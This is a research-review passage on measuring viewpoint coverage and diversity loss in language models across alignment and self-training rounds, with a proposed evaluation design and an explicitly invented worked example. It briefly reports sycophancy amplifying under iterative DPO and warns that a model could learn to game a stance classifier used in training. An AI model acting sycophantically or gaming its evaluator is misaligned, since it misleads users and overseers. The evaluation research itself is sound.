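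The exact figures depend on the radius. For the rope task, the models' coverage was 40% of the human sample's at the median radius, 21% at the 25th percentile and 60% at the 75th. The models had lower average coverage than people at every radius Yang and colleagues tried. The researchers also had two people and two language models judge 600 pairs of neighbouring texts. Among human rope uses that the method counted as covered, the nearest model response was clearly similar in 77% of judgements, compared with 23% for uncovered ones. For events in the fan fiction, the figures were 32% and 11%, so a nearby story often had a different plot. Yang and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the fan fiction comparison. The model wrote complete short stories on request, while the human texts were short excerpts written for a fan community.

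The tasks contain no moral or political positions, and the method would have to change to measure them. It uses the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2, which usually placed the contradicting text closer in Blair and colleagues' hard triplets. An essay against lying to a friend could therefore "cover" a human essay in favour of it. Comparing only texts with the same stance label would prevent this, but the method would then depend on a stance classifier.

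### Long answers and invented views

A model can increase its coverage by writing more. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that an OvertonScore always improves when an answer adds perspectives, although longer answers are harder to read and including one group's perspective can reduce another group's approval. This is true of the formal definition, but ratings from participants might not improve, because someone may feel less well represented when their view takes up one paragraph in twenty.

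One remedy is to report validity alongside coverage. Validity is the share of views in the output that people in the reference set hold. It corresponds to precision, and coverage corresponds to recall. Suppose people in the reference set hold four views. One answer presents only two of them, so its coverage is 0.5 and its validity is 1. Another presents all four along with six that nobody in the set holds, so its coverage is 1 and its validity is 0.4. The second answer ranks higher on coverage alone, but the first has the higher F1 score, at 0.67 compared with 0.57.

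Validity falls when an answer includes invented views but not when it is long, since an answer can discuss four genuine views at a thousand words each. Comparing answers of equal length controls for length separately. Perfect validity is also the wrong goal, because a model that repeats the most common opinions will have excellent validity. Yang and colleagues found that the in-boundary rate, which is a kind of validity, was higher for models than for people. About 10% of their second sample fell outside the boundary, even though people had written all of it. A score well above the human one may therefore be a sign of narrowness.

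### What counts as representing a view

Every coverage score depends on what counts as representing a view. Lake, Choi and Durrett, whose work on alignment is discussed below, asked a judge to label answers "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Their prompt applies "both" to an answer that gives information from the positive and negative perspectives. An essay that argues for a policy at length and gives its opponents one sentence would arguably qualify. Under IssueBench's labels, the same essay would be "mostly pro", and the policy's opponents might rate it 2 out of 5 for how well it represents them. All three judgements are reasonable, but they measure different things: whether a view appears at all, how the space is divided between views, and whether the people who hold a view think it is represented well.

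Coverage scores also depend on the judging model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to include several perspectives in an answer and scores them with natural language inference, which tests whether a text implies a given statement. The researchers repeated the evaluation with other inference models and a stricter cut-off. For Modular Pluralism, an existing method, the published average scores with five perspectives include 31.4 and 60.3, depending on the evaluation set-up. The newly trained models beat Modular Pluralism in every set-up, so the ranking held even though the scores changed. A coverage of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge, its prompt and its cut-off, and comparing a model with its earlier version requires keeping all three the same.

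### Views that the reference set lacks

If nobody in the human sample holds a view, omitting it doesn't lower a model's coverage. With about 60 people per question, as in OvertonBench, a view held by 2% of the population has a 30% chance of being absent from the sample, and one held by 1% has a 55% chance. A model that expressed an absent view would gain no coverage and would lose validity. Coverage is therefore least able to detect the loss of the rarest views, which are also the most likely to disappear from a model's output.

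Wright and colleagues used an estimate of completeness for factual claims. Applied to the question about conversion therapy, the same estimate implies that the next participant would have had almost a one in five chance of forming a new cluster. That figure is probably inflated by the clustering algorithm, which starts a new cluster for people who vote unusually, but it suggests that 60 people were too few to map opinion on this question.

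A larger sample from the same source won't add the views of people the source excludes. WildSCOPE contains what Reddit users chose to write, and a reviewer noted that they are disproportionately male. OvertonBench's participants were all English-speaking Americans. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to name the population and to record who judged a perspective reasonable, since that determines whose range of opinion the score describes. To monitor a model over time, researchers can also include the views it expressed before further training. If the model later omitted one of those views, its coverage would fall even if no participant had mentioned that view.

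### Whether variety moves into longer answers

A drop in variety across samples may sometimes be harmless, if each answer covers more perspectives. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this explains much of the apparent loss of diversity in alignment, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. On their account, a base model spreads information over many short answers, some of them irrelevant or unhelpful, while alignment suppresses the unhelpful material and produces longer answers that each combine information from several of the short ones.

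Suppose a base model argues for "yes" in half of its answers to a yes-or-no question and for "no" in the other half. After alignment, every answer presents both sides. The average coverage of an answer rises from 0.5 to 1. But if "both" counts as a position, the effective number of positions falls from 2 to 1, which looks like a collapse in diversity even though every reader now sees both views.

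The argument explains why a balanced model can have very low entropy, and why answers from different models may resemble one another. In the Swedish election study, for example, a count of stances would record little variety in GPT's mostly neutral texts, even where they argued both sides. It is also a good reason to distrust claims of lost viewpoints that rest only on similarity between answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) describes a dispute over such a claim. An earlier study had reported that, on 26,000 open-ended queries, models repeat themselves and repeat one another even more. A re-examination found that 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers exceeded the study's threshold for similarity, though some of the effect remained.

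If the variety had moved entirely into single answers, those answers should cover most human views, but OvertonBench suggests that they don't. A typical answer covered 39% of the clusters, while the eight models' answers together covered 69%, so it left out many views that other models expressed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also criticise Lake and colleagues for relying on yes-or-no questions. An answer that presents both sides of such a question covers every view by definition, whereas participants held six distinct views on gun control. These results don't refute the argument, because OvertonBench included no base models, whose answers might cover less than 39%.

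One-sided answers are harder to reconcile with the idea that variety lost between answers reappears within them. On IssueBench, GPT-4o-mini took a side on about half of the issues in response to neutral prompts, and those answers included little of the opposing view. In the colour task of Murthy and colleagues, models trained on feedback generally gave less diverse answers, and because each answer was a single colour, it couldn't make up for the lost variety by combining several responses. Colour associations are very different from moral opinions, however, and the result shows only that alignment can reduce variety between answers without adding any within them.

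The most direct test would measure average coverage per answer and pooled coverage over many answers, for the same model before and after alignment. If average coverage rose and pooled coverage stayed the same, the model would still express as many views overall, but its answers would be longer and each would include more of them. If pooled coverage fell, some views would have disappeared, even if each answer looked balanced.

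## Tracking viewpoint loss across rounds of self-training

Comparing a model before and after alignment covers one step of training. Self-training repeats that step, so small losses in each round could eventually eliminate a viewpoint. Most experiments on repeated training have tracked wording and embedding distance, which can stay constant while opinions converge. A few have instead tracked political lean, personality traits or social bias, and their results differ on whether self-training strengthens, weakens or leaves unchanged a model's existing tendencies.

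### Political lean over twenty generations

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tweets by US senators and tracked the political lean of the output over 20 generations. Each generation was a fresh base model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, trained on texts from a shared pool. Its tweets were then added to the pool along with new human ones, so earlier generations influenced later ones only through their texts. A larger model judged the lean of 250 generated tweets at a time, and the researchers ran the experiment with five random seeds.

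The experiment used five mixtures of human tweets, from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. When the human tweets leaned strongly to either side, the generated ones moved towards neutral. When the human tweets leaned moderately left, the generated ones moved further left, and when they leaned moderately right, the generated ones ended up leaning left.

A pull towards a single point slightly left of centre could produce all of these results. For example, if lean is scored from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and 20 generations move the output 80% of the way to −0.2, output that starts at −0.8 ends at −0.32, so its bias shrinks. Output that starts at −0.1 ends at −0.18, so its bias grows, and output that starts at 0.1 ends at −0.14, so its bias reverses. More extreme starting points also move further, as Kovač and colleagues observed. They didn't fit such a model, but there is a theoretical reason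 to expect something like it. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies a result about chains of learners, each of whom learns from the previous one's output. If the learners update by Bayes' rule, the chain converges on their prior assumptions, whatever the first data were. For a language model, those assumptions would include any lean from its original training.

When Kovač and colleagues sorted the tweets into eight bins, the share of neutral tweets tended to rise and the shares of extreme left and extreme right tweets tended to fall, while the moderate shares seemed to stay the same. The average lean conceals part of this change because opposite extremes cancel out, so losing both can leave the average at zero. In separate runs on the senators' tweets, semantic diversity fell only slightly. This hints that strong opinions can fade while the spread of embeddings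 barely changes, though the runs used different mixtures of human data and can't be compared directly.

### Traits that persist, fade or grow

Ze Wang and others found that GPT-2's political bias grew as it trained repeatedly on political documents it had written. Kovač and colleagues object that such studies didn't examine how the choice of human data affected their conclusions. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) cite Wang's experiment and test whether such growth is usual, using newer models and seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism they call "lucky".

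The first model learned a trait from a small set of training examples, and each later generation was trained on the previous one's output. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the answers to 12 questions expressed the trait, from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in any cycle from the fourth on, the score was at least 15 points above that of the first trained model.

When every cycle restarted from the original model, most traits persisted or faded. Only 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents showed amplification. Amplification was also rare in question-and-answer training, and it was sensitive to small changes. The lucky trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but almost disappeared when it had learned from 26. When Roe and colleagues repeated some of these cases ten times with new random seeds, growth recurred in five repeats for sycophancy and in none for the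 lucky trait. When they also retrained the first model, neither trait grew again.

Traits grew under a wide range of settings, however, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Each cycle continued from the previous model's weights and trained the model to favour that previous model's answers over the original model's. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this growth, so a developer who keeps updating the same model on its own preferred answers seems to run a greater risk than one who retrains from a fixed starting point.

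The average score can stay the same while a minority position disappears. If verdicts on the friendly lie are scored 100 for "wrong", 50 for "it depends" and 0 for "permissible", the original 60/30/10 split averages 75, and so does a 50/50/0 split, which has no "permissible" verdicts. The 15-point threshold can also miss a large change. A move from the original split to 80/17/3 raises the average only to 88.5, so it wouldn't count as amplification, even though "permissible" has lost 70% of its share.

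### Whether other damage gives a warning

Ordinary quality checks would catch narrowing opinions if the text always visibly deteriorated at the same time. When Roe and colleagues restarted from the original model, coherence usually fell where a trait grew, and one model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis. Under continued DPO, the text often remained coherent, although sentences became much shorter. The models' branching factor, which measures how widely they spread probability over possible continuations, rose at first along with the trait, so the answers were becoming less predictable while expressing the same attitude more strongly.

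*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) provides more direct evidence by tracking a social bias alongside lexical diversity and general accuracy. Proskurina and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them, for five rounds. To measure bias, they gave the model human biographies and had it choose between two professions for each. They calculated the gap in accuracy between biographies of men and women within each profession, then took the root mean square of these gaps so that one favouring men couldn't cancel one favouring women.

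The table shows this gap in percentage points, followed by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In all three columns, each round of training continued from the previous round's model. "Continuations" means that the model completed the openings of human biographies, and "from examples" means that it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human ones.

| Further rounds | Continuations | From examples | Human text only |
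|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1% | 13.2 / 42.1% | 13.2 / 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 / 42.0% | 16.4 / 40.6% | 12.6 / 40.3% |
| 2 | 15.4 / 39.5% | 18.8 / 38.8% | 11.3 / 38.2% |
| 3 | 15.9 / 35.5% | 15.6 / 29.2% | 12.4 / 36.3% |
| 4 | 20.4 / 33.8% | 13.9 / 26.9% | 12.6 / 34.6% |
| 5 | 19.4 / 32.1% | 13.5 / 24.6% | – |

With continuations, the gap grew in the first round, before general accuracy had changed much. In the human-text column, accuracy fell almost as far over four rounds as it did with continuations, but the gap didn't grow. So repeated training alone accounts for most of the lost accuracy, while the wider gap seems to come from the generated text.

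The column for biographies written from examples complicates the claim that bias builds up steadily. Its gap widened for two rounds and then returned almost to its starting value, so comparing only the first and last rounds would miss the change. As the gap narrowed, MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing and accuracy on professions dropped from 80% to 72%. A model that only guessed would treat men and women alike, so general deterioration may have masked the bias.

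Proskurina and colleagues also report that lexical diversity changed modestly with continuations, while the gaps for some professions changed greatly. For nurses, the advantage for women's biographies grew from 9 points to 43. Some of this change is probably noise. The gap for fashion models went from 21 points in favour of women to 24 in favour of men in a single round, and the published results include one run per setting. The study also measures how well a model recognises professions rather than what it argues.

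None of these experiments tracked both moral stance and text diversity in the same runs. The argument that self-training can remove moral positions without affecting wording is therefore based on related quantities, such as political lean and occupational bias, and on the known weaknesses of text diversity measures.

### When the order of the index changes the verdict

Even with the right categories, whether a diversity index rises or falls can depend on how much weight it gives rare categories. Srivastava (2026) demonstrated this with words in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, training GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds at various sampling temperatures. Srivastava then compared the first and last models using entropies, which are the logarithms of Hill numbers, of different orders.

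At a training temperature of 1, with no unlikely words cut off, the last model had lost rare words. It used 24% fewer different words in a text of 13,000 words, so the Hill number of order 0 fell. The Hill number of order 2 rose by 88%, mainly because the most common words made up less of the text. In a comparison of longer texts, "the" dropped from 4.9% to 1.8% of all words.

As the training temperature rose, measured diversity switched from loss to gain at a different temperature for each order: about 0.93 for order infinity, 0.96 for order 2, 1.00 for order 1 and 1.04 for order 0. At 0.98, two researchers measuring the same texts could therefore report opposite results, a gain if they used order 2 or infinity and a loss if they used order 0 or 1. The direction of change also depended on the amount of text measured. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the last model trained at temperature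 1 used more distinct words than the first.

Hill numbers of different orders can also move in opposite directions when they are computed on positions. If the verdicts move from 60/30/10 to 50/50/0, the Hill number of order 0 falls from 3 to 2 and the one of order 1 falls from 2.45 to 2, but the one of order infinity rises from 1.67 to 2. Reporting only order infinity would therefore show a gain in diversity even though a position had disappeared. When the largest position grows and all the others shrink, as in the move to 97/3/0, no Hill number can rise, so the choice of order affects only how large the loss appears.

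Srivastava also found that whether diversity measures rise or fall doesn't reliably indicate whether a model has deteriorated. At temperature 1, distinct-2, distinct-3 and self-BLEU all changed by less than 0.03, while the model became 3.8 times worse at predicting human text, as measured by perplexity. Training on human text could also lead a model to use fewer distinct words more evenly, the same pattern as before, while its predictions improved. Srivastava therefore recommends reporting several orders of diversity at a stated text length, along with a separate measure of quality.

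### Comparing the results

| Experiment | What passed to the next round | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovač and colleagues | Generated and human texts | Political lean | Shrank, grew or reversed |
| Roe and colleagues, restarted | Generated texts | Strength of an added trait | Mostly constant or fading |
| Roe and colleagues, continued DPO | Generated texts and weights | Strength of an added trait | Often grew |
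| Proskurina and colleagues, restarted | Generated texts | Occupational gender gap | Rose from 13.2 to 17.9 or 18.9 |
| Proskurina and colleagues, continued | Generated texts and weights | Occupational gender gap | Rose to 19.4, or rose and returned to 13.5 |
| Srivastava | Generated texts and weights | Word frequencies | Depended on temperature and order |

Whether the weights carry over between rounds explains the contrast within Roe and colleagues' work, but not the growth of the gender gap in the restarted runs. The origin of the bias may also matter. Roe and colleagues added traits that the original model hardly showed, so a pull back towards that model would weaken them. A bias that the original model already had could survive or grow under the same pull.

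This explanation fits the political results reasonably well but fits the gender gap poorly. That gap was 10.3 points in the original model and 13.2 after training on human biographies, so a pull towards either figure should have kept it small. No single rule covers all the results, and it would be unsafe to predict from them what will happen to a particular moral position. Most of the models were also small, and none of the experiments matched the scale and variety of a commercial system's training data.

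### Default answers and answers on request

A model that no longer expresses a position in its ordinary answers may still express it when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, where answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, where instructions to adopt another perspective stop working. The experiments tracked both losses across checkpoints, but they didn't involve self-training, since the training answers came from a fixed dataset.

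Dierking and colleagues used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each expressing one end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained three models towards each end of six dimensions, one end at a time. They tested each model on new questions, first with a neutral prompt and then with an instruction to follow a stated principle. They counted a question as steerable only if the model could follow both principles.

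With ordinary fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before the end of the first pass through the data. Their ability to follow the opposite principle declined more gradually. Both effects extended to work and family questions, even though the training data included none. A test of default answers alone would therefore have given similar results at an early checkpoint, when users could still get the other view, and at a late one, when they mostly couldn't.

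Some models that no longer picked the opposing option in a multiple-choice question could still argue for it in their own words, though further training weakened this ability too. An experiment that used only multiple choice would therefore date the loss of a viewpoint earlier than it occurs in the essays users ask for.

To find out why steering failed, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which answer expressed a given principle, without asking them to adopt it. On most questions where steering failed, the model also couldn't identify the matching answer, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures. A little training on this recognition task raised both recognition and steerability in Llama 3.1 from near zero to over 90%, while the model's default answers mostly stayed on the side it had been trained toward. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which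 may explain part of the recovery. Still, the result suggests that a view can become inaccessible without being permanently erased.

They also propose a way to protect default answers, called stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses target shares for the perspectives, and training penalises departures from them. In theory, the best share for a perspective is proportional to

(share without the penalty)^(1−α) × (target share)^α,

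where α runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. If training without the penalty would give a 97/3 split and the target is 60/40, then α = 0.5 gives about 87/13.

In practice, the method pools stances over many prompts, because estimating their shares for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet a 60/40 target by always taking one side on 60% of the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider pooled shares the more natural target, but someone who repeatedly asked such a model the same question would get the same side every time.

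### A measuring design

These experiments suggest a direct test of whether self-training removes viewpoints. The test needs a fixed set of contested questions, each in several wordings, kept out of the training data. The model from each round answers them with the same sampling settings, even if its training text was generated with different ones. Srivastava used one fixed sampler so that differences between rounds came from the models rather than the sampling. Each question also needs prompts that ask for each position by name, to measure steerability separately from default answers.

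The questions should cover every subject area in the training data. Kovač and colleagues found that the properties of data from one website had little effect on text generated for another. Only 3 of the 21 statistically significant effects were between sites. A model could therefore lose variety on medical ethics while its answers on taxation stayed as varied as before.

The baseline is the model before any self-training. A second copy should train for the same number of rounds on human text, since the biographies experiment showed that some changes come from repeated training alone. Comparing the model with a human reference distribution shows whether it is moving towards or away from a specific population. The training data can't always serve as that reference. If a model learns from extremely partisan tweets and drifts towards neutral, it moves away from its data but perhaps closer to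 the general public.

The same classifier, with its version, prompt and cut-offs unchanged, should label the stance of outputs in every round. People should also label a sample from each round to check whether the classifier's error rates drift. The classifier should play no part in training or in selecting training texts, because the model may then learn to produce outputs that receive varied labels without expressing varied viewpoints.

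The whole process needs several runs with different random seeds. If a position disappears in one run out of ten, five runs have only a 41% chance of including such a case (1 − 0.9⁵). Pure chance can also remove positions, and its average effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each new model exactly reproduces the shares in n training answers, drawn independently from the previous model. Let C be the chance that two answers take the same position, which is the sum of the squared shares. Two answers from the new model trace back to the same training answer with probability 1/n, and otherwise agree with probability C. The expected chance of agreement is therefore

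1/n + (1 − 1/n)C,

which means that the chance of disagreement, 1 − C, shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n each round. Srivastava traces this result to earlier work on model collapse. For the 60/30/10 split, disagreement starts at 0.54. After ten rounds it would average 0.32 with 20 training answers per round and 0.53 with 1,000. A much faster decline would suggest a systematic pull towards one position.

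Averaging over runs can hide viewpoint loss caused by chance. Chance doesn't change a position's expected share, so if the process continued until every run was unanimous, about 60% of runs would end with "wrong", 30% with "it depends" and 10% with "permissible". The average shares would still be about 60/30/10, although every model had lost two of its three positions. The effective number must therefore be calculated for each run before averaging.

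Each round needs measures of both viewpoint diversity and text diversity, plus a check on coherence. Comparing only the first and last rounds can miss changes in between. In one setting, the gender gap rose and fell within five rounds. Similarly, in Guo, Wu and Yiu's study of linguistic structure, one measure of how systematically form follows meaning peaked at 0.47 after three rounds and fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

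### A worked example

The invented results below are for the friendly-lie question, with 300 answers per round. Round 0 is the model before self-training. The mean pairwise distances follow from the values assumed earlier for the spread within and between stances (W = 0.30 and d² = 0.10).

| Measure | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong / depends / permissible | 60 / 30 / 10% | 80 / 17 / 3% | 97 / 3 / 0% |
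| Effective number of positions | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.14 |
| Total variation from round 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Positions above a 5% share | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Defends "permissible" when asked | 95% | 94% | 70% |
| Distinct-2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 1 − self-BLEU | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.327 | 0.317 | 0.303 |

Someone who saw only the last three rows would probably continue training after round 1, because the text measures barely change. The total variation shows that the answers have changed a lot, but only the shares show which position is disappearing.

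Only the steerability row shows how well the model can still defend "permissible" when asked. After round 1, most users no longer see that position unless they ask for it, but the model still defends it competently. By round 2, asking for it works less well. If the developer wants to keep the position available, it is better to stop after round 1.

With a 5% threshold, "permissible" counts as lost in round 1, although about nine of the 300 answers still express it. The threshold prevents a few classification errors from making a lost position appear present, but a position with a true share of 5% would fall below it by chance in about half of all samples. The zero in round 2 doesn't prove that the position has disappeared, since a sample of 300 answers can easily miss a position with a share below 1%.

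### Reading stance and wording together

When wording and stance both stay stable across rounds, neither measure shows a loss. The reasons given for each stance may still have narrowed, as in the earlier example, where every verdict was eventually justified by trust alone. Counting the distinct reasons within each stance would show whether they have.

If wording becomes less varied but the share of outputs taking each stance stays the same, the model is probably repeating phrases or relying on templates. This hurts style, and perhaps quality, but readers still encounter the same range of stances. The hand-labelled sample should confirm that the shares are stable.

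In the worked example, the wording stays stable while the range of stances narrows, which is the pattern that text measures are most likely to miss. The next step is to check whether the loss is larger than chance would produce, recurs across seeds, and is absent from the copy trained on human text. Comparing the outputs with the human reference shows whether the model no longer expresses a view that many people hold. Starting with varied wording does not protect against loss, since Kovač and colleagues found that human data with greater lexical diversity tended to lead to larger losses of quality and semantic diversity.

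If diversity of viewpoint and wording both fall, the model's opinions and prose may be converging together, or the model may have begun to break down. Stance labels are meaningful only for coherent answers, since a string of emojis expresses no position on lying to a friend. Recalculating each position's share from the coherent answers alone shows whether the narrowing remains, and the number of discarded answers should be reported with the result. Breakdown can also raise the effective number of positions if a classifier labels gibberish almost at random.
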